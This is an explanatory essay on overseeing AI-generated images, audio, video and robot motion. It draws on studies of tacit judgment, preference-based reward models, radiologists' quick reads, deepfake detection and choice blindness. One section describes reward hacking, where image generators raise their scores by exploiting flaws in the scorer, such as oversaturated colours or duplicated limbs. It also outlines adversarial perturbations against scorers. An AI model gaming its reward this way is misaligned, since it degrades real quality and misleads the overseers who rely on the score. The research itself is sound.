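# Overseeing AI Outputs That People Judge at a Glance and Cannot Explain: Images, Sound, Video and Robot Motion

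## Background: judging images, sound and movement without giving reasons

Overseeing an AI system means judging its outputs to train it, test it or decide whether to rely on it. When the output is an image, a voice, a video clip or a robot's movement, people usually judge it quickly and give no reasons. Someone can feel within a second or two that a face looks wrong but be unable to say why. If the feeling is reliable, it is a tacit judgment, which is one that a person makes well without being able to state what it is based on. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." One of his examples was a familiar face, which people recognize at a glance although any description they could give would fit millions of other faces.

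People seem to judge picture quality in much the same way. Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* that people easily tell good images from bad ones and largely agree with each other, but scientists still understand little about how they do it.

Suppose a rater at a company that builds image generators sees two portraits side by side, both generated from the prompt "an old fisherman at dawn". After two seconds she clicks on the left one. When a colleague asks why, she says the other one looked off, but she can't explain further.

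### From a click to a trained generator

Two seconds is fast but within the normal range for this work. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, collected choices of this kind on a large scale. Their guidelines asked raters to weigh several qualities, including detail and artistry, and then "choose the one you prefer". On the two sample pairs with reported timings, raters took 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average, and the fastest answered in about one second. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. From these newly rated pairs, the researchers kept for training only those where the answers gave them more than 95 percent confidence in the winner, which removes many of the cases where people really differ.

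Researchers then use the clicks to train a scorer, a model that predicts how people would rate an output. They call it a reward model when they train another system on its scores. The scorer HPSv3 has two parts: a vision-language model that processes the image together with its prompt, and a small added network that turns the result into a single score.

The rater never gave a score, of course. She only said which of two images she preferred. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance that an image wins to the difference between the two scores:

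P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the left portrait has a score of 3 and the right one a score of 2. The gap is 1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the model predicts that the left portrait will win 1/1.37, or about 73 percent, of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

For each stored click, the training program calculates the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice, then adjusts the network to raise it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the left portrait scores 1 higher, a click on the left gives a penalty of 0.31 and a click on the right gives 1.31, so surprising clicks change the scorer more. Ma and colleagues have their network output a bell curve for each score instead of a single value, to allow for careless or divided raters. The finished scorer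 agreed with the human choice on 76.9 percent of test pairs from their own dataset and 66.8 percent from an older one.

Only the differences between scores are meaningful in this model. Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 10 alone doesn't show whether an image is good. The size of the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one image over the other, not how much better they think it is. If nearly everyone chooses an image because its background is slightly cleaner, the gap can be as wide as the one between a good portrait and a ruined one.

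*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a developer can use the finished scorer. The simpler way leaves the generator unchanged. It produces a batch of images for one prompt, and the user receives the image with the highest score. The other way changes the generator through reinforcement learning, as Ma and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image generator. For each prompt, the generator produced several images, HPSv3 scored them, and the training program shifted the generator towards the images that scored above their group's average. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the generator moves further from its original state. After a few hundred rounds, the generator tends to produce different images, and the many two-second clicks used to train the scorer have helped determine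 how they differ.

### What a stated reason gives an overseer

By comparison, a programmer who rejects a piece of code because it crashes when the input list is empty gives a reason that others can use. Her colleagues can check it by running the code on an empty list, and they can apply the same test to programs she has never seen. The test also settles the dispute if another reviewer insists that the code is fine. A mathematician who objects that line four of a proof does not follow from line three gives a similar kind of reason.

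Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that developers can often check a text model's output for correctness or factual accuracy, whereas the scores they use for images are mostly imperfect stand-ins for what people want. This difference is one of degree, because no test can show that a poem is good, and people may make up their reasons after deciding. Still, when someone gives a false reason for a judgment about code, testing it will usually show that it is false.

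None of this is available with the portraits. The rater reported no steps, so her supervisor cannot find where she went wrong. He has no rule for the next portrait, only more examples. If a second rater clicks on the right-hand image, the supervisor can ask a third and count votes, but the count will not show whether the dissenter was careless or was the only one to notice a malformed ear.

The developer also loses information. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* that a choice between two images does not show which aspect of them drove it. The images usually differ in style, faults and how well they match the prompt, all at once, and a scorer can predict many of the choices from style alone.

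Su and colleagues found signs that this happens. They gave scorers one image with two captions, so that looks could not affect the answer, and checked whether the correct caption scored higher. On one test, where the two captions name the same things in different arrangements, HPSv3 was right 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they treat as the model HPSv3 was trained from, was right 83.4 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as HPSv3's starting point, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But Su and colleagues saw the same kind of decline when they trained a smaller model on preference pairs themselves. Learning to predict the clicks had made the models worse at telling what was in the picture. To counter this, they added training pairs with one image and two captions, where only the match to the prompt can explain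 the answer.

Asking raters to mark what looks wrong in an image demands much less than asking them to explain it, but it can still make them agree much more. Eldesokey and colleagues asked six raters, all with postgraduate training in computer vision or machine learning, to grade generated images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from faults. Agreement was poor, at 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On 62 percent of the images, at least two raters were two or more points apart. When the same raters instead brushed over the regions that looked faulty, agreement rose to 0.82. This figure only measures agreement on how much of the image looked wrong, because the researchers converted each marking to a share of the image's area. Two raters who marked different hands of the same size would count as agreeing.

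### Taste, plausibility and outside fact

A quick judgment can be about quite different things, and what counts as getting it wrong changes with them.

Whether one portrait has more pleasing light than another is a matter of taste, so the only standard available is people's considered judgment, the one they would reach after looking carefully. A rater's click is an error if she would take it back after looking carefully. If two raters still disagree after a long look, neither has made a mistake. Eldesokey and colleagues kept a plain rating scale for aesthetic quality but treated faults and misspelled words in more detail. This seems right, since there is no particular region to mark when a picture is merely dull.

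How closely a quick choice matches a considered judgment depends partly on who is choosing. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), expert raters had to spend at least ten seconds on each pair of paintings, and their median times ranged from 21 to 28 seconds. According to *PrefGen* (2025), crowd workers are more likely than experts to go by colour and style and to decide on a first impression. In that study, 50 crowd workers favoured the same image generator as the experts, but by wider margins, so judging quickly may exaggerate a preference without necessarily reversing it.

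A rater who checks whether a hand has five fingers is judging plausibility, that is, whether the thing in the picture could look like that. The standard is common knowledge of how the world looks, and the rater can miss a fault or report one that isn't there. A second person can correct her by pointing and counting. Faults of this kind that a system leaves in the images or sounds it generates are called artifacts.

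People share a standard of plausibility, so they can write part of it down. The rater instructions for *ImageReward* (2023), an earlier scorer, specify that Spider-Man has two legs and a unicorn one horn. They also count eating noodles by hand as an error, though this is a matter of manners more than anatomy. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) gave raters a longer list, including missing or additional body parts, distorted objects and nonsensical text, with exceptions where the prompt had asked for such things. The list ends with any other artifact not covered above, so the researchers evidently expected raters to notice faults that no rule had anticipated. They also had to restrain the raters, who marked more faces and hands than necessary.

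Liang and colleagues collected separate ratings for plausibility and aesthetics, then used them to test what PickScore, a scorer that other researchers had trained on users' choices between images, had learned. PickScore's scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the plausibility ratings, 0.13 with the aesthetic ratings and 0.35 with ratings of how well the image matched the prompt. A model that Liang and colleagues trained on the separate ratings reached 0.69 for plausibility. The comparison puts PickScore at a disadvantage because it was trained on choices between images for the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. Even so, the near-zero correlation with plausibility is a reason not to assume that a preference score accounts for malformed hands.

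Other quick judgments are about facts outside the image or video. When a radiologist glances at a scan and suspects a tumour, or a viewer watches a video and decides that a robot has opened a drawer, the picture is only evidence of what happened or what is there. Polanyi made this point about doctors, who use a disease's appearance to diagnose its presence. These judgments are wrong if there is no tumour or the drawer did not open, which a biopsy or a sensor on the drawer can show. A hundred raters can agree on what they saw and all be wrong if the camera angle hid that the drawer never moved.

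The benefit of adding raters therefore depends on what they are judging. For taste, more raters give a better estimate of what people like, which is what we want to measure. For plausibility, they make it more likely that someone notices the sixth finger. For outside facts, they help only as far as the picture contains the answer, and beyond that even unanimous agreement is no evidence. A single click can combine all three kinds of judgment. The rater may have chosen the fisherman for the warm light and overlooked his hand, but the click in the training data would be the same if she had checked it.

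### Flaws in a scorer, accidental and deliberate

Any scorer trained on such clicks will overrate some images. Suppose it scores images with strong colours slightly too high. When a generator produces a batch of images for one prompt, the more saturated ones score above average, and the training program shifts the generator towards them. The next batch is more saturated, and the process repeats, with scores rising throughout. Reward hacking means gaining score through flaws in the scorer without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the true quality to get worse, and they report generators that earned high scores with artifacts such as duplicated limbs. Picking the best-scoring image from a large batch carries a milder form of the same risk, since the scorer is more likely to have overrated the winner than the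 others.

People can also look for flaws on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter a model's answer. With access to the network, an attacker can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score, and change all the pixels together. The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of the change. If colour values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 means that no value may move by more than 8 steps, which a casual viewer would probably not notice. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on perturbed inputs labelled with the correct answers, so that small changes no longer alter its output.

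Researchers often use a measure called AUROC to report how well a scorer or detector separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, ten images with artifacts and ten without make 100 pairs with one of each. If a detector gives the faulty image the higher score in 80 of those pairs, its AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise far too many alarms if its user sets the threshold badly.

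### Images, sound, video and robot motion

A still image is the easiest of these outputs to oversee because it stays on the screen, and a rater with doubts can look again and count the fingers on a hand. Sound is harder because a listener cannot hear two voices side by side as she can view two portraits. She has to compare the voice she is hearing with her memory of the other, and replaying them only refreshes that memory. Video has the same difficulty, and a fault may also last for only a few frames in one corner while the viewer is looking at a face. She can pause and step through the clip, but then she no longer sees the movement, which may be where the fault is.

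People usually judge robot motion from single-camera video, so they may be unable to tell whether the gripper is holding a cup or is only in front of it. They are also judging largely facts about the physical world, because the robot has acted on real objects. If it has knocked the cup off the table, a low rating comes too late to prevent the damage.

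## Experiments on how accurate quick judgments are

To measure how accurate quick judgments are, researchers need a question whose answer they can check. Mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) work well because a biopsy can confirm that a suspicious spot is cancer, and a clear screening two years later is good evidence that there was none. Radiologists who specialise in mammograms often read thousands a year, so their quick judgments draw on a lot of practice.

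### Half a second with a mammogram

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer*, tested 23 breast specialists at a radiology meeting on the "gist" of mammograms, the overall impression a viewer gets from a glimpse. Each reader looked at a cross in the middle of a screen, then saw a mammogram of one breast for half a second, followed by a white shape that cut off further processing of the image. Readers then rated the mammogram on a slider from 0 (certainly normal) to 100 (certainly abnormal) and were not told whether they were right.

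The 200 images came in five groups of 40. The first group showed cancers confirmed by biopsy, and the second showed the healthy breast of women who had cancer in the other breast. The third and fourth groups came from women whose cancer was found only two years later. In hindsight, specialists could see signs of the cancer in the third group but not in the fourth. The fifth group came from women who stayed free of cancer, and the researchers compared the other four groups with it.

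Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The median was 0.81 for visible cancers, between 0.64 and 0.65 for both the healthy breasts and the signs visible in hindsight, and 0.56 for the earlier images with no visible sign.

Suppose a reader sets her threshold so that she wrongly flags 10 percent of normal images, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. She will then catch about half of the visible cancers. She will also flag about 14 percent of the images that show no sign yet, barely more than the 10 percent she would flag by guessing. Brennan and colleagues call the signal quite small.

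Readers' scores also varied a lot, from 0.65 to 0.92 on visible cancers and from 0.45 to 0.67 on the images without signs. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on the images without signs, and the researchers count all 20 as having shown the ability. This is too generous, because with 40 images of each kind, someone who only guesses will score between about 0.37 and 0.63 in most tests, and only two readers scored above that range. The evidence comes from the group as a whole, since guessing would put about half of the readers below 0.5 and only three scored that low.

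Because every reader saw the same images, a few unusual images could have skewed all their scores in the same direction. Brennan and colleagues first removed the two images without signs that had the highest average scores, and the readers still did better than chance. They also averaged the scores of the two best readers, which gave an AUROC of 0.71, and had to remove the 23 highest-scoring of the 40 images before it fell below 0.5. In a third test, the difference between these images and the normal ones stayed statistically significant until ten were removed. The 0.71 is inflated because the two best readers were picked after the results were known, but the first test included every reader and also suggests that a few unusual images don't explain the result. Breast density, which is linked to cancer risk, did not differ significantly between the groups of images.

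### Detecting a cancer without locating it

Experiments by the psychologist Karla Evans and colleagues, described in *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018), found that radiologists can sense that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to point to the problem. In one experiment, radiologists saw single-breast mammograms for half a second, said whether each was abnormal, and then clicked on a blank outline to show where. Their detection corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, again assuming bell curves of equal width. But their clicks did not hit the abnormality significantly more often than the 6 percent expected by chance.

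This result is a measured example of what Polanyi described. The radiologists could tell that something was wrong but not where, so they could not have begun to explain their judgment to a colleague. Evans and colleagues concluded that the glimpse provides a signal spread across the whole image, which can prompt a more thorough search but does not direct it to any one place.

Carrigan and colleagues doubted this and ran a similar experiment with 12 experts, who had an average of 22 years' experience. Half of the 160 mammograms contained a single mass. The experts saw each image for a quarter of a second or a full second, pressed a key for "normal" or "mass", and then clicked on the location. Even at a quarter of a second, they had some idea where to click. When they correctly detected a mass, they clicked inside it 35 percent of the time in breasts with little dense tissue and 11 percent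 of the time in dense breasts, where masses are harder to see. A random click would hit the mass 4.4 percent of the time.

Many of the missed clicks were close to the mass. When the researchers accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of it, the success rate in dense breasts rose to 20 percent, compared with 9 percent for random clicks. Other clicks landed on normal tissue that looked suspicious. In one image, three radiologists clicked on the same harmless feature, so their answer of "mass" was probably correct only by coincidence.

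Guessing can also make it look as if people detect masses without locating them. Suppose a reader reports a mass on 25 percent of normal images and on 11 of 20 images that contain one. She may have seen and located only 8 of the masses. If she guessed "mass" on a quarter of the other 12 images, she would be right 3 more times but would usually click in the wrong place. Those 3 correct guesses would look like detection without location. In images of dense breasts, the closest match to those Evans used, Carrigan and colleagues found no more of these trials than lucky guesses would explain.

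Evans and colleagues included distortions of the tissue that have no distinct lump to click on, whereas Carrigan and colleagues used only masses. For ordinary masses, it now seems likely that experts get a rough sense of location along with the feeling that something is wrong. But finding the lesion cannot explain why readers give slightly higher scores than normal to images with no lesion to click on, such as those of the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or those taken before any sign appears. In Brennan's experiment, the two best readers' scores for visible cancers also did not depend on the lesion's size or its distance from the centre of the screen, although they should have if readers were catching a lucky glimpse of it.

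Some evidence also comes from real screening. Brennan and colleagues cite research on women whom radiologists called back because something felt wrong, although the radiologists could not locate a cancer. Over the next 3 to 10 years, these women were between 1.4 and 6.6 times as likely to develop large, aggressive cancers as women who were not called back.

People may also register where something is without being able to report it. Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, showed 26 radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and asked them to press a key as soon as a faint grey dot appeared. The radiologists responded faster when the dot was on the same side as a lung nodule, although the nodule was irrelevant to their task. The nodule had drawn their attention to that side, whether or not they could have pointed to it.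 Turning the X-rays upside down reversed the effect, so it was not simply a response to a bright spot.

### First impressions with more time

Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, found no clear sign that a longer look makes first impressions of mammograms either less or more accurate. Sixteen radiologists saw the mammograms for half a second. Another 11 could look for as long as they liked but were told to follow their "gut feeling" and not to search. This second group took about 5.5 seconds per image, including the time to give a rating. They did somewhat better on one measure of accuracy but not reliably better on another, AUROC. The groups were small, and the half-second group saw both breasts at once while the others saw only one, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from looking longer.

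It also isn't evidence against careful examination. In earlier laboratory work that Raat and colleagues cite, radiologists who could examine mammograms freely reached the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.91, compared with about 0.76 after a quarter of a second. Extending a first impression by a few seconds seems to improve accuracy little, but searching the image improves it a lot when there is something to find.

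Raat and colleagues gave the same task to 23 students with no medical training, after a short slide presentation on how to read mammograms. Overall, the students did no better than chance, with or without a time limit. They rated the images from women who would later develop cancer as more normal than the normal ones. The researchers traced this to their selection of images, in which those from women who later developed cancer happened to show less dense tissue. The students were apparently responding consistently to density and mistaking it for a sign of cancer.

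### Synthetic faces, voices and video

In most experiments, people notice fake faces and voices less readily than radiologists notice tumours, even though nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice with faces and voices. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), the largest meta-analysis, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Deepfakes are media generated or altered with AI to look or sound real. The preprint, *As good as chance*, reports average accuracy of 53 percent for images, 57 percent for video and 62 percent for audio, where guessing gives 50. The margins of error were wide, especially for audio, and all included 50 percent.

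Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and concluded that people beat chance, with an accuracy of 56.1 percent. This differs little from chance in practice, because someone who is right 56 times in 100 is not much use for checking an image's origin, whether or not the result is statistically significant.

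Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report AUROC in *Is this real?*, so their results are on the same scale as the radiologists'. They asked 2,203 students to rate 100 real and 100 synthetic faces from fake to real, with at least three seconds to look at each. The average AUROC was 0.53. The students classified 67 percent of the real faces and 69 percent of the synthetic faces as real. Another 1,901 students rated ten-second video clips, half of them manipulated, and had a higher average AUROC of 0.67.

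The still images contained enough information to tell real faces from synthetic ones, although the students failed to do so. A neural network that other researchers had trained to detect synthetic images classified 97 percent of the same faces correctly. On the videos, however, people were right 63 percent of the time, while the better of two detectors was right only 49 percent.

People sometimes do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated faces. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed people single faces for up to ten seconds and asked whether each was real. Two groups of ordinary participants identified only 30 and 31 percent of the synthetic faces. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, identified 41 percent. A habit of answering "real" could explain these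 low scores, so the researchers had other participants pick the synthetic face from two shown side by side. Untrained people with ordinary ability still scored below chance.

People who consistently score below chance must be noticing some difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Gray and colleagues describe one proposed explanation: synthetic faces tend to be closer to the average face and therefore seem more familiar. If so, the participants resemble the students who mistook density for cancer, because they are reliably sensing how typical a face is and mistaking that for evidence of where it came from.

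Listeners do somewhat better with voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers. When 300 listeners heard one clip at a time, they correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, and they were more accurate with longer clips. Another 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, the typical listener answered "same person" 83 percent of the time. The figure was 11 percent for two real speakers with similar voices, so listeners were not just answering "same" every time. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones do not yet sound more human than real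 voices, although some synthetic faces do look more human than real ones.

### The effects of time and training

Longer viewing helps people recognize AI-generated images if the images contain visible faults. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a public website where 50,444 people judged whether images of people, often in detailed scenes, were real photographs or AI-generated. After the first five images, the site randomly limited how long each image stayed visible. Accuracy on AI-generated images was 72 percent at one second, 77 percent at five, 80 percent at ten and 82 percent at twenty. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds, perhaps because no particular detail proves that a photograph is real.

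The extra time helped most with objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings. Accuracy on images with such faults rose by 18 percent when viewing time went from one second to unlimited. It rose by 11 percent for distorted bodies and for artificial-looking styles, which people can more often notice at first glance. A rater who compares images in two seconds is therefore likely to notice an odd-looking face but miss a guitar with slack strings.

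More time does not help much when the images have few visible faults. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 participants judged a set of deliberately difficult images. They were right only 54 percent of the time, although they took an average of 7.3 seconds per answer.

Short training has had modest and uneven effects. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing people typical faults in synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and giving them ten practice faces with feedback. The training improved performance about equally for ordinary participants and super-recognizers, which suggests that super-recognizers had been relying on something other than those faults. Trained super-recognizers performed above chance. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short session raised accuracy by only 3.69 percentage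 points. People got better at spotting synthetic faces but worse at recognizing real ones, probably because they had become more suspicious in general.

Training can also have the opposite effect and reduce false alarms. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute course, after which their accuracy rose by 9 points. Most of the gain came from real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. This matters for oversight because someone who learns to distrust everything will catch more fakes but also flag more real images, so her warnings will be less informative.

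Telling people the answers has a limited effect. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge 40 videos, told them after each one whether it was real or fake, and then showed them the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3 to 68.0 percent on one set of videos and from 59.5 to 68.2 percent on another. Participants changed roughly three in ten of their answers, some from right to wrong. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy. Because the videos were the same both times, people may have improved by remembering individual answers, so the experiment does not show that they would do better on new videos.

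### Why radiologists do better

Comparing specialists who looked for tumours with students and website visitors who looked for deepfakes exaggerates how much harder deepfakes are to spot. Untrained people do no better than chance on mammograms either, so much of the gap in accuracy must come from expertise.

People have learned to recognise acquaintances and read expressions, but until recently they never had to decide whether a face belonged to a real person. Someone who scrolls past a synthetic portrait usually doesn't find out that it was synthetic. Radiologists can learn from biopsies whether their suspicions were right, although for an image without visible signs of cancer the answer comes years later, if at all. Whatever they sense in those images may be a by-product of what they have learned from visible cancers. In Brennan's experiment, readers who did well on visible cancers also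 tended to do well on the images without signs, which fits this explanation. But both results depend on the same 40 normal images, which alone would make them correlate.

A radiologist's experience also keeps its value because tumours look much the same from one decade to the next. But generators change every few months, and many of the faults that gave away the images of 2024 are rarer in newer ones. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) therefore treats people's ability to detect synthetic portraits as specific to the time when it is measured. Several of the newest experiments used faces or videos from systems that were years old, so their results may overstate how well people would do with the output of current systems.

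Finally, developers build generators to make convincing images, whereas tumours do not develop in order to look harmless to radiologists. The synthetic faces that Gray and colleagues used came from a pair of competing networks. One learned to tell synthetic faces from real ones, and the other learned to make faces that the first would misclassify as real. Many newer generators do not use competing networks, but their users still choose which images to publish. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues kept their 450 most convincing images out of more than 3,000. When they later generated new images from some of the same prompts and used them without selection, 84 percent were easier to identify as AI-generated than the chosen ones. People can also compute changes to an image that mislead viewers who see it briefly.

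None of these experiments varies practice, stability and deliberate deception separately, so they do not show how much each one matters. But a rater who judges generated images is worse off than a radiologist on all three. She knows what hands look like, but she rarely learns which faults she missed, and the next version of the generator will make different ones. If developers train that version on a scorer that imitates her judgments, training will push it to remove the faults she notices much more than the faults she misses. Her accuracy on today's images is therefore a poor predictor of her accuracy on images from the next version.

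Her taste is harder to test this way because there is no outside fact to check it against. Researchers could ask people to choose between two portraits after half a second and again after a long look, and count how often they keep their first choice. But people might keep it because the glance was enough or because they had become attached to it. Giving the short and long looks to different people, as Raat and colleagues did with radiologists, would remove the attachment. If the two groups chose differently, however, the researchers could not tell whether a longer look would have changed anyone's mind or whether the groups had different tastes.

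## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

A company could ask its raters for written reasons as well as clicks. The rater who preferred the left-hand fisherman might write that the other man's eyes looked lifeless. If she chose because of the eyes, her supervisor can check the eyes in other portraits and the developer can work on them. If she only thought of the eyes when she had to give a reason, her answer will lead them both to the wrong fault.

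Her supervisor can't tell from what she wrote which of these happened. Psychologists have learned more by controlling what influences a choice, or by secretly changing its result, and then asking people to explain the choice.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passing shoppers which pair was the best quality. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

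Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by observing their own thinking. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86 percent of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the shorter version predicted that the description would have almost the same effect. The two groups probably drew on the same general beliefs about what moves readers.

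People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold towards his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students said the features had made them dislike him, when in fact they found the features irritating because they disliked him. An image rater who dislikes a portrait because it seems cold overall could similarly find fault with its hands and then blame them for her dislike.

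The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They expected people to be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, so a rater who says she rejected a portrait because the man had three arms is probably right.

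The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have concluded too much from the stockings experiment. It argues that they confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help developers much, because they need to know what caused a decision to fix the generator.

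### Choices between listed features

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more encouraging evidence. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films.

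Many people had considered only one attribute, which made this easy. Excluding these people, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The researchers also showed each person's choices to someone else, who tried to work out the weights and did worse than the person who had chosen. So people apparently knew something about how they chose that they could not have learned just by reviewing their choices.

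The homes and films came with lists of possible reasons, but a portrait has no such list. A rater who weighs sharpness against colour because her instructions name both may well be able to report how she weighed them. But if she felt within a second that a face looked wrong, she may not know what made it look wrong, like the radiologists who sensed a cancer but could not locate it.

### Swapped photographs

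The stockings study shows that position influenced the group, but any one shopper may still have chosen the last pair for its feel. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these trials, he used a card trick to give them the one they had rejected.

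Participants reported 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people had as long as they liked to choose, they reported no more than 27 percent. The overall figure was at most 26 percent when it included swaps that people identified after the experiment. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness". They also described an experiment with such swaps to participants who had noticed nothing, and 84 percent of these participants believed they would have noticed the swaps.

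Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had chosen, for example praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

Because true and false explanations looked so similar, Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people routinely invent their reasons. This goes further than the evidence, since an accurate account can read like an invented one. But the similarity does mean that an overseer cannot judge whether a reason is genuine by how specific or confident it sounds.

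*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Other laboratories have obtained similar results. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), 32 people in Singapore completed a computer version and reported 17 percent of swaps at the time. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014), about 10 percent of the 87 adolescents tested reported a swap between two classroom chairs.

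Many more people reported something afterwards, however. By the end, 75 percent of Taya's participants had mentioned a problem of this kind, and about 56 percent of the adolescents identified the swap in a questionnaire. Some may have been guessing, but the gap suggests that silence during the experiment is a poor measure of what people noticed.

Forgetting does not seem to explain why people fail to object either. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how likeable faces were on a ten-point scale, then secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants objected to 41 percent of the changes. The researchers later admitted changing some ratings and asked participants for their original ones. People gave the altered number in only about 3 percent of cases and came within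 one point of their original rating in 84 percent. They may have remembered their ratings or judged the faces again, but either way the false rating had not replaced their own opinion.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people also confidently rejected the outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action. People checking a result may therefore rely partly on whether their own movement went as planned.

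### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Nobody had asked Johansson's participants to report errors, and objecting would have meant suggesting that the experimenter had made a mistake or tricked them. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps without mentioning them. They measured participants' pupil size, because pupils widen when people are surprised.

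In the first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the one in each pair that they thought others had rated as more beautiful. In eight trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They looked at it for five seconds and then explained why they had chosen it. At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

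Participants objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83 percent of the swaps they had not objected to, and they rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants who had objected to only some swaps often said they stayed silent about others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

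Participants' pupils were wider after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they objected. The exception was swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, for which the widening was not statistically significant. But this comparison included only 16 trials from 11 people, too few to show whether those swaps had gone unnoticed.

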